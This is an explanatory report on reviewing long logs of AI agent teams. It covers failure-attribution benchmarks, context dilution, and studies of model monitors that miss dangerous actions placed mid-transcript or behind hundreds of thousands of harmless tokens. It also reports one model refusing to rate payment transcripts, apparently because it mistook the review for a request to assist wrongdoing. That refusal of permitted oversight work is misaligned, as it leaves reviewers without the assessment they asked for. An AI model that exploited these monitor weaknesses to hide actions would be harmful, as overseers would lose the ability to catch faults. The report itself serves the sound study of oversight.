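# Reviewing long records of many interacting AI agents: the limits of one central reviewer and of agent-by-agent review

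## The joint record of an agent team and what a reviewer is asked to find

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that divide a task among themselves and exchange messages and files while they work. Each run can leave a log. When the result is wrong, or someone wants to know whether to trust it, a reviewer, either a person or another AI model, has to work out from the log what happened. One reviewer can read the whole log, or several can each read one agent's part. A single reviewer uses a smaller share of the evidence as the log grows, while reviewers who each read only one agent's part miss faults that arise between agents.

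The agents are large language models, programs that read and produce text, with ordinary software around them. *Evolve as a Team* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits an agent into a backbone model and a scaffold, which comprises the agent's role instruction, task strategy, tools and memory mechanism. The model cannot open a web page or run a program by itself, so it uses tool calls. In a tool call, the model writes a request in a fixed format, the scaffold carries it out, and the result comes back to the model as text. A step is one action by one agent, whether a tool call, a message or a piece of planning, together with the input the agent saw and the output it produced.

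Models process text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. A thousand tokens is roughly 750 English words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once, and long tasks strain this limit. Hao and colleagues describe tasks that take hundreds of steps and millions of tokens. They see this as the main reason to use teams, since each agent can then handle a smaller subtask in a shorter, more coherent context.

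Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, has a team feature that works this way. According to *agent teams*, the feature's documentation page, one session acts as the lead and starts teammates, each with its own context window. A new teammate loads the project's general instructions and a prompt from the lead, but not the lead's conversation history. Messages go into the recipient's mailbox, a file on disk, and a shared task list shows which jobs are pending, in progress or completed. An agent's findings therefore reach another agent only if somebody sends them in a message or leaves them in a file that the other agent opens.

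Each agent therefore leaves a trace of its own. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, list what such traces contain: instructions, search queries and the documents they return, tool calls and their outputs, memory operations, intermediate claims, messages between agents and final responses. The joint record is the whole team's log. Hao and colleagues write it as

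τ = Interleave(τ₁, …, τ_N, B)

where τ₁ to τ_N are the traces of the N agents and B stands for whatever crosses between them, such as messages and shared files.

### An invented run

Take an invented team of four that builds a program to forecast a company's costs. A researcher, a planner, a coder and a tester take 60 steps each, 240 in all. At about 1,500 tokens a step, the joint record comes to 360,000 tokens and each agent trace to 90,000. The finished program puts the costs too low by a factor of a thousand. Four steps matter:

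| Step | Agent | Input | Output |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 58 | Researcher | The company's accounts | A message to the planner: yearly costs are 4,200, in thousands of dollars |
| 61 | Planner | The researcher's message | A specification for the coder: yearly costs are 4,200 |
| 140 | Coder | The planner's specification | Code that treats the figure as 4,200 dollars |
| 225 | Tester | The code and the planner's specification | A pass, because the code matches the specification |

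The number itself stays the same from start to finish. Anyone who searched the record for "4,200" would find it intact at every stage.

### What a flat log leaves out

The easiest way to give this run to a reviewer is to print all 240 outputs in order as one long text. That text would not show which messages each agent received. The researcher's message at step 58 says the figure is "in thousands of dollars", but the coder, which used the figure at step 140, never received that message. Its input contained the planner's specification, which did not include the unit. A reviewer who read only the printout would naturally conclude that the coder ignored a unit the team had already stated.

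Who&When, the first benchmark for this kind of review, has this gap. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, compiling 184 failure cases from 127 multi-agent systems. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that its logs record what the agents produced but not the prompts and messages each one received. By their count, a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from such a log in at least 21% of the cases. That figure comes from their own analysis, in a paper that introduces a rival benchmark, but the coder's case shows how the problem arises. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, holds 220 failed runs. It stores the complete input and output of every step, with raw tool logs where a tool was used, and includes the agents' prompts and tools and the system's code for every run.

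Including agents' full inputs makes records long, and these inputs often repeat messages that appear elsewhere in the log. This repetition probably explains why the TraceElephant runs are so long. Hao and colleagues report a median of only 21 steps per run, yet more than half of the runs exceed 128,000 tokens.

A printed log also has to list the steps in some order, and that order may mean little. Zhang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both assume that exactly one agent acts at each step, in which case the order is real. But the teammates that Anthropic describes work in parallel. Suppose that at step 139 the researcher had sent the coder a note about the unit. The printout would show the note before step 140, but the coder might have begun step 140 minutes earlier, without having read the note. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (2026) treats a log as one possible ordering of a partial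 order, a set of steps in which some must precede others and the rest could run in either order or at the same time. A reviewer cannot tell from one log which steps could have overlapped. That requires several logs of the same kind of task, whose order varies enough to rule out a fixed dependency.

Even the number of steps depends on how the logger divides up a run. Chen and colleagues recounted the Who&When runs of a system called Magentic-One and found an average of 28.8 calls to a language model, while the log shows almost 80 steps. The log's count is higher because it splits the choice of the next agent to speak into several entries.

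Several researchers have therefore replaced the list with a graph. Wang (2026), in *AgentTrace*, draws an arrow from one action to another if the same agent took both in succession, if the first sent a message that the second received, or if the first produced data that the second used. In 550 synthetic runs of 8 to 15 steps, 61% of the arrows joined successive actions of one agent, 27% were messages and 12% were data. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) likewise describes a run as a graph of events over time, including delegations, tool calls, messages and the summaries that sub-agents return.

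In *Causal-Temporal Event Graphs* (2026), each sub-agent builds its own trace and passes the finished trace to the agent that called it, so the traces form a well-formed graph without a central coordinator. This method requires every event to have a single causal parent. The tester's verdict at step 225 depends on both the code and the specification, so the graph would have to leave out one of those links. Any graph is also limited by what its log records. We can only guess at the arrow from step 61 to step 140 if nobody recorded what the coder received.

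### Detecting, attributing and reconstructing

People who ask for a review may want different things from it. The most basic question is whether anything went wrong. For the invented run, this is easy to answer if someone knows the company's true costs but hard otherwise, because every check inside the team came out clean. A good final answer doesn't prove that nothing went wrong, since a team can be right by luck. Wang and colleagues point out that a correct answer does not show which evidence supported it or whether the tool calls along the way were justified.

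In failure attribution, a reviewer is given a run known to have failed and must identify which agent caused the failure and at which step. Researchers score this by agent-level accuracy (how often the reviewer names the right agent) and step-level accuracy (how often it names the exact step). Who&When and TraceElephant contain only failed runs, so a reviewer never has to decide whether a run contains a fault, and a high score is not evidence that it can detect one. A reviewer could do well at attribution and still raise false alarms on more than half of all sound runs.

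Reconstruction means working out how the failure came about, which requires the links between the steps as well as the steps themselves. Wang starts where the error shows and follows the links backwards, collecting every earlier action that could have contributed. This leads from the tester's verdict to the code and the specification, and then to the researcher's message. Someone still has to determine what each of these candidates contributed. Wang and colleagues usefully distinguish what influenced an outcome from what was good evidence for it. A false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without being good evidence for anything. Similarly, the specification influenced the tester's verdict although it was good evidence only of what the planner had asked for and gave no evidence about the unit.

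The difference between attribution and reconstruction matters most for repairs. A reviewer might correctly name the planner and step 61, and so earn full marks for attribution, while believing that the planner had copied the wrong number when it had in fact left out the unit. Anyone who acted on that review would add a check on digits, which would not catch the next missing unit.

### One reader or one reader per agent

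In central review, one reviewer reads the whole joint record, while in local review each reviewer reads only one agent's trace. Hao and colleagues call these the global and local schemes and describe the strengths of each in terms of global coverage and local fidelity. Global coverage is how much of the joint record, including the links between agents, a reviewer can see. Local fidelity is how accurately a reviewer takes in the details of what it reads.

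A central reviewer of the invented run has complete coverage. Its input includes both the unit at step 58 and the dollars at step 140, which are 82 steps, or about 123,000 tokens, apart. A context window large enough for all 360,000 tokens does not guarantee that the reviewer will connect the two, which is a question of fidelity.

The coder's local reviewer has a quarter as much to read. It finds a specification that gives a number without a unit and code that uses the number as written, so it has no reason to object. If traces include inputs, the planner's trace contains both the message with the unit and the specification without it, and a careful reviewer of that trace could notice the omission. But that reviewer could not tell whether the omission did any harm, since the coder might have known the unit from somewhere else. Hao and colleagues argue that coverage and fidelity trade off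 against each other as records grow, and propose review with exchange, in which local reviewers share findings with one another before reaching a verdict.

### Which step is responsible

The invented run has one of two answers for these reviewers to find, depending on the definition.

Zhang and colleagues define responsibility for a failed run by whether correcting a mistake would have made the run succeed. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent i makes a mistake at step t. Replacing it with a correct action, while keeping the earlier steps fixed and letting the later ones adjust, gives a new run τ′. The mistake is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0. If a run contains several decisive mistakes, the definition picks the earliest.

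The researcher made no mistake at step 58, since its message gave the unit. If the planner had kept the unit at step 61, the coder would have scaled the figure correctly. The run would also have produced the right result if the coder had asked about the unit at step 140, or if the tester had gone back to the researcher's message at step 225. All three steps are decisive, and the planner is responsible because step 61 is the earliest.

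Zhang and colleagues' definition of a decisive error has the later actions adjust "accordingly to ensure correctness" once the error is corrected. Taken literally, this makes nearly any early slip decisive. If a harmless misspelling at step 10 is corrected and every later action then comes out right, the failure becomes a success, and the misspelling counts as decisive. The definition works only if the correction is the sole reason the later steps change.

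Chen and colleagues look for the point of no return. Their responsible step is the earliest one at which failure becomes inevitable:

t* = min { t : every feasible continuation after step t ends in failure }

They add a rule about roles. If an early mistake is still recoverable because a later agent is explicitly responsible for checking and correcting it, they blame the step where that later agent fails to do so. In their example, one agent makes up a fact, and two steps later a verifier whose job is to catch such errors misses it, so they blame the verifier's step.

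Under the second definition, which agent is responsible for the failure in the invented run depends on the tester's instructions. If they make the tester responsible for the correctness of the program's figures, the run was recoverable until step 225, where the tester only compared the code with the specification, and the blame falls on the tester. If they ask only for a check of the code against the specification, the tester did its job, no agent after the planner had a duty to catch the missing unit, and the blame goes back to step 61. The two definitions name different agents only in the first case. A reviewer who has the full text of all 240 steps but not the tester's instructions cannot apply the second definition.

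Language models vary from one run to the next, so there is almost always some feasible continuation in which the coder asks about the unit or the tester happens to check the accounts. By the formula alone, failure would therefore become inevitable only near the very end of most runs. The rule about roles keeps the answer from falling that late by counting only explicit duties, but it also makes the answer depend on how carefully somebody wrote the role descriptions.

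Neither definition seems right for every purpose. A developer who wants to stop the error at its source needs to know about the planner, while one who wants to know why the error wasn't caught needs to know about the tester. Both definitions also rely on the word "earliest", which is clear when one agent acts at a time but not when two mistakes happen in parallel.

Human annotators supplied the labels in the benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues told their annotators to choose the agent with the most serious mistake if several agents made mistakes, which is a different criterion from the earliest decisive mistake. An annotator might well think it worse to assume a unit than to omit one, and so label the coder and step 140, an answer that neither definition would give.

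*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) questions whether a failed run has a single responsible step. The researchers gave 289 logs to three expert annotators, with no guidance on what a correct strategy would look like, and let them mark as many steps as they wished. The experts disagreed about the failure-inducing step in up to about 60% of cases. The researchers conclude that a failed run can have several valid attributions, each of which depends on what the observer thinks the team should have done.

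Some of that disagreement probably comes from the open instructions. Chen and colleagues' annotators had a definition to apply and had to choose one step. Their first-round Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A stated rule seems to help, but even with one, the experts did not always pick the same step before discussing it. A model's answer of "planner, step 61" can be right by one benchmark's rule and wrong by the other's, even if the model read the record correctly.

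## How a longer record lowers the share of evidence a model reviewer uses

A central reviewer of the invented cost-forecasting run could have the whole joint record in its input and still fail to connect the researcher's unit with the coder's mistake. One reason is context dilution, which means that a reader uses a smaller share of the evidence as the surrounding text grows, even when all the text fits in the context window.

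An early example comes from Anthropic's Claude 2.1, which had a window of 200,000 tokens. Willison (2023), a programmer who blogs about language models, reported a test in which the model had to answer a question from one sentence buried deep in a long text, and it scored 27%. Anthropic then ended the prompt with an opening for the model's answer, which said that the most relevant sentence would follow, and the score rose to 98%. The long text was the same both times, so the model had access to the sentence even when it scored 27%. The popular name for the problem, "context rot", dates from June 2025, when Willison (2025) quoted the forum commenter who coined it.

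To measure dilution, a tester has to keep the question and the evidence fixed and change only the amount of other text. *ATLAS* (2026), a long-context benchmark, separates how much text a model accepts, what it can do with that text, and how its performance falls with length. An advertised window size is a measure of only the first. Most tests report accuracy, which is an imperfect measure of the share of evidence used, because a reviewer can guess correctly or can use the evidence but misjudge it. Hao and colleagues' formal model treats the share itself as a function of length.

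### Truncation, position, distraction and score drift

Several other problems also produce wrong verdicts on long records, and they need different repairs.

The simplest cause is truncation. If a record exceeds the model's context window, the software around the model cuts off the excess. With a window of 128,000 tokens, a reviewer of the invented run might receive only steps 1 to 85 and miss the coder's step 140. This mechanism is not in doubt, and a large enough window prevents it.

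Dilution affects text that did get in. The usual explanation starts from attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the tokens it has already read while it processes the next one. The weights add up to 1. In the simplest case, the token that matters has a relevance score s and each of the other n − 1 tokens has a score of 0, so the weight of the important token is

w = e^s / (e^s + n − 1)

With s = 10, that token gets about 69% of the weight in a text of 10,000 tokens and about 6% in one of 360,000. Real models make many such calculations in parallel and in successive layers, and training can raise the scores of relevant tokens. The formula therefore shows how length could weaken a signal, but doesn't prove that it does in any given model. Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) found in *Context Rot* that 18 models became less reliable on deliberately simple tasks as the input grew. They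 work for Chroma, which sells retrieval software and so has an interest in the result. The report's project page leaves the mechanism to future work and says more training may make performance more consistent.

Even at a fixed length, the position of evidence affects how well models use it. In 2023, researchers reported that models used evidence at the beginning and end of a text better than evidence in the middle, a pattern they called "lost in the middle". Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones show the same pattern. *General Decision Models* (2026) divided texts into five equal stretches and recorded which one held the supporting sentence. All three models tested, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, were least accurate when the sentence was near the middle, even in texts of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Proposed causes include the way models encode position, which can favour nearby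 text, and the fact that every later token can draw on the opening ones. The effect is much better established than either cause. In a record of 240 steps, the coder's step 140 is near the middle, where models are likely to use evidence least well.

Distraction comes from text that resembles the evidence. The figure 4,200 appears in several places in the invented run, and only some of them give the unit. In the formula, if k lookalikes have the same score s as the right token, that token gets at most 1/(k + 1) of the weight, however short the text is. A short log full of near-copies could therefore be harder to read than a long one full of unrelated work. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) describes tests meant to isolate the effect of length by adding irrelevant text while keeping the evidence and the difficulty constant. Length and distraction can rarely be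 separated in a joint record, because nearly all of it concerns the same task and the agents' inputs repeat one another's messages. Tests with irrelevant padding may therefore understate how much a real log impairs a reviewer.

Score drift is a change in a reviewer's ratings caused by a run's length rather than its content. Suppose a reviewer rates suspicion from 1 to 5 and gives every long run one point more than it deserves. Sound and faulty runs stay equally far apart, so a correction for length would fix this. But if the ratings of sound and faulty runs converge as runs get longer, no correction can separate them. The evidence for drift is thin and comes mainly from one study of monitors, discussed below.

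### Finding a fact and following a change

In early long-context tests, a model had to find one sentence hidden in a long text. Current models get nearly perfect scores on these tests, so the scores are a poor guide to how well a model would review a log.

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) compared this ability, called recall, with state tracking and pattern learning in 30 models, on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. State tracking means working out the result of many changes in sequence, such as the final lines of a file after a series of edits. Pattern learning means inferring a tendency from many observations, such as a chess player's style from past games. Leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, had nearly perfect recall at 512,000 tokens, but on three of the synthetic tracking tasks they were often no better than a naive baseline, and sometimes worse. As inputs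 grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, some models lost as much as 80% of their performance on the new tasks.

Finding which unit the researcher reported is a recall task. To find what went wrong, a reviewer has to follow the figure from agent to agent and note which agents had the unit at each step, which is closer to state tracking.

The tracking results, however, reflect more than dilution. A longer tracking task contains more changes to follow, and missing one can make the answer wrong. Yen and colleagues also told the models not to rely on code for these tasks. A reviewer with a programming tool could trace edits to a file mechanically, although it would still have to interpret the agents' messages. The pattern-learning results are better evidence of dilution, because the extra text in those tasks supplies more relevant examples and should make them easier. Some models improved at moderate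 lengths, but performance then declined.

In a larger set of question-answering tests, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. All did worse at the longer length, by a median of 10.4 percentage points. Many also invented more answers about things that were not in the documents. For GLM 4.5 Air, the rate rose from 3.37% to 12.43%. In a review of a joint record, this kind of error could lead a reviewer to report a message that no agent sent.

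Researchers disagree about how to lengthen a text fairly. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) uses texts at their natural length because cutting a text may remove evidence and padding may disturb attention. But its short texts, of about 1,000 tokens, come from one dataset and its long texts, of about 95,000, come from another. Performance could therefore drop on the long texts because the second dataset has harder questions. Padding is artificial, but it keeps the evidence the same.

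A reviewer can also lose track of its own instructions. *How Agent Skills Fail under Long Contexts* (2026) gave a coding agent running GPT-5.4-mini the same code audit, with the same 24 checks on its output, at different context lengths. The agent passed 8 of 10 runs with about 11,000 characters of context and 3 of 10 with about 299,000 characters of relevant material. Ten runs per condition are too few to estimate the size of the effect. The researchers checked for lost requirements, among other failures. This kind of failure matters for central review because the reviewer has to apply the same definition of responsibility across the whole log.

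*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) describes another failure, in which four open models gave premature, uncertain answers as their searches grew longer. A reviewer that did the same might blame the coder before tracing the figure back to the planner.

### Missed actions in transcripts of several hundred thousand tokens

Model monitors do a job similar to a central reviewer's. They read the transcript of an agent's work and decide whether a person should look at anything in it. The next studies use transcripts from single agents, so they test how well a monitor reads but don't cover the links between agents. Attribution accuracy also falls as the logs of agent teams get longer.

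In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 as monitors of coding agent transcripts. Some transcripts contained a dangerous action surrounded by harmless work from other sessions. The monitors gave yes-or-no answers. Their instructions differed slightly to keep false alarms on harmless transcripts below 2%, so comparisons between transcript lengths are more reliable than comparisons between models.

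The monitors missed the action 2 to 30 times as often when it came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity as when it appeared alone. Since a miss rate can't exceed 100%, the monitor with the thirtyfold increase missed at most 3.3% of cases in short transcripts, so a developer who tested it only on those would have thought it excellent.

Detection also depended on the action's position, and was again worst in the middle of the record. With 500,000 tokens before the action and 100,000 after it, a model that answered without extended reasoning caught only about 5% of cases. The detection rate of Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning fell much less. More reasoning usually helped, but it did not help GPT-5.4 in the test where harmless work came only before the action.

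Martin and Roger tried several remedies. Reminding the monitor after each tool call to look for dangerous actions helped it catch obvious ones, but not subtle ones with 300,000 tokens on each side. Having the monitor read the transcript at several points as it grew also helped, because the action was then closer to the end in at least one reading. This takes more computation because the monitor rereads the early part of the transcript each time.

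The training results were weaker. GPT-4.1, trained on transcripts of 65,000 tokens, improved a lot on a test that closely resembled the training material but showed no statistically significant gain on a more varied test. Training on artificial business logs brought a small gain on the first test and made the model worse on the second. These were preliminary attempts with an older model, so they are weak evidence of what a large training effort could achieve.

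All the dangerous actions in this study sat within a short stretch of the transcript. The researchers expect actions spread over many steps to be even harder to detect, but they didn't test any. In the invented run, the evidence is spread out like this, and a reviewer has to compare steps 58, 61 and 140 to notice the missing unit.

### Suspicion scores that stop separating sound runs from faulty ones

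A yes-or-no answer does not show whether a monitor noticed less or became more cautious. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) had seven Claude models, from the 3.5, 4 and 4.5 families, rate suspicion from 1 to 5. In each transcript, an agent read a user's emails to find out what she owed her friends and then paid them. Every faulty transcript had a matching version that was identical except for the fault. The four kinds of fault were a payment to the wrong address, a payment to someone who did not hold the role the user had named, a large payment split into several parts, and a payment from a budget the user had excluded. For each kind, the researchers made 20 transcripts for every combination of six length ranges and three positions of the fault.

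Their main measure is the suspicion gap, the mean score of the faulty transcripts minus that of the sound ones:

Δ = μ_faulty − μ_sound

The baseline monitor received the whole transcript and a general instruction to look for anything that would concern the user. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap between the monitor's suspicion scores for faulty and sound runs fell to roughly zero above 50,000 tokens. According to the abstract, monitors rated sound runs as more suspicious than faulty ones beyond 30,000 tokens. The reversal may be slight, since the gap is so close to zero, but a monitor that gives both groups the same scores can't identify the faulty runs.

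Length explains only part of this. For the wrong role and the excluded budget, the baseline separated the runs poorly at every length. As transcripts grew longer, its performance dropped most sharply for the wrong address and the divided payment. However, the longest divided-payment transcripts get only about 6% of their tokens from added events, compared with 57.5% for the wrong address. Something else must have made those transcripts long, so the short and long runs may also differ in other ways.

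Yang and colleagues attribute the high scores of sound runs to overloaded monitors, which rate a long run as suspicious by default when they cannot keep track of it. Their experiment did not test this explanation directly.

The proposed remedy is a two-stage ledger. One model reads the whole transcript and, under neutral instructions, extracts the relevant facts into a structured list. Another model reads only the list and gives the rating. With the ledger, Sonnet 4.5's gap stayed above 1.5 for most kinds of fault in transcripts longer than 50,000 tokens. All seven models improved on the excluded budget, but Haiku 3.5, the weakest, gained little on the more complex faults.

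The ledger's neutral wording also avoided refusals. Under the general instruction, Haiku 4.5 refused to assess any of the divided-payment transcripts shorter than 40,000 tokens, apparently because it mistook the task for a request to help with the wrongdoing. But the ledger was sometimes so neutral that the second model failed to recognise what it described, and the suspicion scores were low.

For the invented run, a ledger of figures and their units would be short:

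| Step | Agent | Figure | Unit given |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 58 | Researcher | 4,200 | Thousands of dollars |
| 61 | Planner | 4,200 | None |
| 140 | Coder | 4,200 | Dollars |

Any competent model could find the fault in this table, but someone first has to know that units are worth listing. The experiment favours the ledger here because the researchers wrote a separate extraction instruction for each kind of fault, while the baseline monitor had only a general one. The comparison therefore changes both the division of the work and the knowledge of what to look for. Someone reviewing an unexplained failure usually lacks that knowledge. The first stage also still has to read the whole record, so dilution can affect what gets into the list.

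Organising the evidence without a language model at least partly avoids both difficulties. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed program to group passages by activity, link related groups and add references back to the source. A monitor then reads the organised version. In tests on records of real programming sessions, seven of eight models improved on all three scores, though the gains were modest. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, went from 0.480, 0.533 and 0.550 to 0.493, 0.585 and 0.610. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) cites earlier work in which monitors often did better when they saw less, and adapts a monitor from that work that quotes passages and then scores the quotes.

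### Absent evidence and unused evidence

A reviewer may miss a fault because it overlooked the evidence or because the text contained none. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, separates these two cases with an experiment. An assistant serves many customers and, in each session, states a personal detail such as a delivery address. A monitor must decide whether the detail belongs to the customer who asked or leaked from another customer's data. In the control condition, Xu draws the correct detail and the other customer's detail at random from the same pool, so a session with a leak looks exactly like one without.

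Xu scores monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks they block and the share of clean sessions they approve. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of the texts of clean sessions and P₁ that of leaking ones. If A is the set of texts that a monitor approves, its balanced accuracy is

BA = ½ [P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½ [P₀(A) − P₁(A)]

The difference in the last bracket is at most the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. So no monitor that reads a single session can score above ½ + ½ TV. In the control condition TV is 0, so the best possible score is 50%, the same as guessing.

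As expected, the average across seven models in the control condition stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% as sessions grew from 2 to 64 turns. These sessions contained no evidence at any length, so the extra text had nothing to dilute.

In another condition, the monitor also received a second run of the same request, made with the other customer's data changed, and an explicit rule to compare the stated values and block the session if they differed. This put the evidence in the text. The average score was 90.0% for single-turn sessions and 86.3% for sessions of 16 turns. The seven models differed widely, though. Between 2 and 64 turns, two of them lost up to 39 points, falling from near-perfect to barely better than chance, while the other five stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. Scores on short sessions did not indicate which models would fail.

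The two failing models were given the evidence and the rule at every length, so their loss came from failing to use them. Better reading could in principle recover that loss, whereas in the control condition only more evidence would help. To tell the two cases apart, one can ask whether a perfectly careful reader could have found the missed fault in the same text. In the invented run, the coder's local reviewer did not have the researcher's unit, but a central reviewer would have had it.

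Models can also leave evidence unused in short texts. In one of Xu's tests, the leaked value was plainly of the wrong kind, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every case, while nine models averaged 60.9%. Adding one sentence that asked whether the value suited the field raised the average from 58.9% to 83.8% for the seven models tested with it. The same sentence made no difference in the control condition. This suggests that much of the ledger's gain could come from its specific instructions, and less from its two stages.

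The comparison rule may also reduce the loss from longer sessions. Monitors that received the second run without the rule lost 9.9 points between single-turn and 16-turn sessions (from 65.8% to 55.9%), while those that had the rule lost 3.7. All these sessions are synthetic, and the monitors are older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Xu also measures length in turns, while the other two studies use tokens, so the lengths are hard to compare.

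### Stronger models and larger windows

With better models, the problem seems to appear only in longer records. Claude 2.1 struggled to use one sentence in a 200,000-token window without help, while leading models in 2026 handle similar recall tasks at 512,000 tokens. Models from the same period also differ widely. *FronTalk* (2026), a test of long programming conversations, found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were fairly robust to length, while Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 declined sharply in later turns.

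However, general ability does not predict robustness well. In the document tests, the largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, ranked 12th at 32,000 tokens and 17th at 128,000, behind several much smaller models. Xu found no association between a model's capability and how much of the available signal it missed, but a sample of nine models could have revealed only a very strong association.

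Extra reasoning usually helped Martin and Roger's monitors, but Yen and colleagues found that raising a model's output limit beyond 16,000 tokens brought no further improvement on their tasks. Some models used all the tokens they were allowed by working through every change one at a time. The results probably differ because a monitor can focus its reasoning on a few suspicious steps, while a model that has to follow thousands of changes cannot skip any. Reconstructing a failure would require some close attention to suspicious steps and some tracking of successive changes.

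A model with a larger context window can take in a long record without truncation, but it may not use the text any better. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) found that training models on longer windows helped up to an intermediate length, but performance tended to level off or decline once the training window was roughly ten to a hundred times the average length of the test texts. In *FronTalk*, Claude 4 Sonnet did better when the researchers restricted its context, at limits as low as 10,000 tokens, though it still did much worse than on single-turn tasks.

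The leading models in *LEAPS* date from mid-2026 or earlier. Later models may show less dilution, particularly if developers train them on long reviews.

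## Finding the responsible agent and step from the whole record

Failure attribution is harder for a central reviewer than monitoring, which only requires noticing that something in a transcript is dangerous. To attribute a failure, the reviewer must pick one step out of dozens, several of which may look flawed. In the first tests in 2025, models found the right step little more often than random guessing. The best current models find it in about half of short logs and in a quarter to two-fifths of long ones.

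### Three ways to show a log to one model

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways for a model to read a log. In all-at-once reading, the model gets the task and the complete log, then names an agent and a step and gives a reason. In step-by-step reading, the log grows one step at a time, and the model judges whether the latest step contains an error that could hinder the task. The review ends at the first error it identifies. In binary search, the model picks the half of the log it judges more likely to contain the critical mistake, then repeats the process within that half until one step is left.

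Step-by-step reading differs from local review because at step i the model has steps 1 to i from every agent. In the invented cost-forecasting run, a step-by-step reviewer at the planner's step 61 would still have the researcher's message from step 58, including the unit. It would not have the later steps, so it could not know whether another agent will correct the mistake.

Stopping at the first "yes" also makes long logs harder, even for a model that reads every step equally well. Suppose the reviewer wrongly objects to a sound step with probability f, and recognises the real fault, at step k, with probability d. If its judgements are independent, its chance of stopping at the right place is

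P = (1 − f)^(k − 1) × d

With f = 2% and k = 61, the first factor is about 0.30, so a reviewer that judges 98% of sound steps correctly would stop too early in about 70% of such runs.

Binary search, by contrast, can discard evidence the model needs later. The invented run has 240 steps, so the second cut falls between steps 60 and 61. A model that chooses correctly both times is left with steps 61 to 120, which don't include the researcher's message unless the log includes the planner's input. The search also needs eight choices to get down to one step, and it cannot recover from a wrong choice.

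The methods differ a lot in how many tokens the reviewer reads. If each of n steps has T tokens, all-at-once reading takes about nT tokens, binary search takes less than 2nT, and step-by-step reading that stops at step k takes Tk(k + 1)/2. For the invented run, all-at-once reading takes about 360,000 tokens, binary search less than 720,000, and step-by-step reading about 2.8 million if the reviewer stops at step 61.

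### Early scores on Who&When

The logs in Who&When come from 127 systems of only two kinds. An algorithm called CaptainAgent assembled 126 of the systems, each for a single task, and their 126 logs have at most 10 steps each. The other system, Magentic-One, is a hand-built team with agents for browsing the web and reading files. Its 58 logs run from 5 to 130 steps.

Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4o on both groups, with and without the correct answer to the team's task. With equal weight for each of the four results, the averages are:

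| Reading order | Right agent | Right step |
| :- | :- | :- |
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best results in the paper's abstract are 53.5% for finding the agent and 14.2% for finding the step, but they come from different reading orders. The order that was best for finding the agent did worse than chance at finding the step, and the order that was best for finding the step beat chance by less than three percentage points. On the short logs, when the reviewer didn't have the correct answer, all three orders found the step less often than the 19.1% expected from random guessing.

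Zhang and colleagues explain the split by arguing that naming an agent requires comparing the behaviour of several, which favours a wide view, while naming a step requires picking out one detail, which is hard in a long text. The first explanation is plausible, but the second fits the data poorly. Step-by-step reading had its biggest lead, 25.5% against 12.5%, on logs of at most 10 steps, where length should hardly matter. On the long logs, it led by 8.8% to 3.5%, or about five logs to two, when the model was not given the correct answer.

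When the researchers sorted the Magentic-One logs into five groups by length, all three methods were less accurate on longer logs, and accuracy fell more steeply for steps than for agents. In the longest group, 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy was close to zero. Context dilution would produce this result, but so would other causes. A longer log has more wrong steps, so a random guess in this group succeeds less than about 1% of the time. The tasks that generate long logs may also be harder to follow. The groups are also small, with 58 logs split among five, so a reviewer that found the faulty step in just one log of the longest group would score several per cent.

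A near miss can still help a developer, who could read the steps around the model's guess. Zhang and colleagues therefore also counted a guess as correct if it fell within a few steps of the label:

| Allowed distance | All at once | Step by step | Binary search |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1 step | 12.1% | 14.7% | 13.8% |
| 2 steps | 19.8% | 16.4% | 19.0% |
| 3 steps | 30.2% | 18.1% | 22.4% |
| 5 steps | 43.1% | 33.6% | 36.2% |

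These figures are for the Magentic-One logs only. All-at-once reading overtakes the other methods once the allowed distance reaches two steps, so it often found roughly the right part of the log. Some of these near misses may be correct. Chen and colleagues found that these logs split the choice of the next speaker into several entries, so a guess two entries away can refer to the same decision. But a distance of five in either direction covers 11 steps, most of a log in the shortest group.

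Zhang and colleagues combined two methods, because reading the whole log at once was better at finding the responsible agent and going step by step was better at finding the step. The hybrid first names an agent from the whole log, then goes step by step but judges only that agent's steps. On the Magentic-One logs it found the right step in 12.28% of cases, against 4.39% for all-at-once reading, but used nearly nine times as many tokens (149,177 against 17,106). It named the right agent in 57% of cases, so when it had the right agent, it found the right step only about one time in five.

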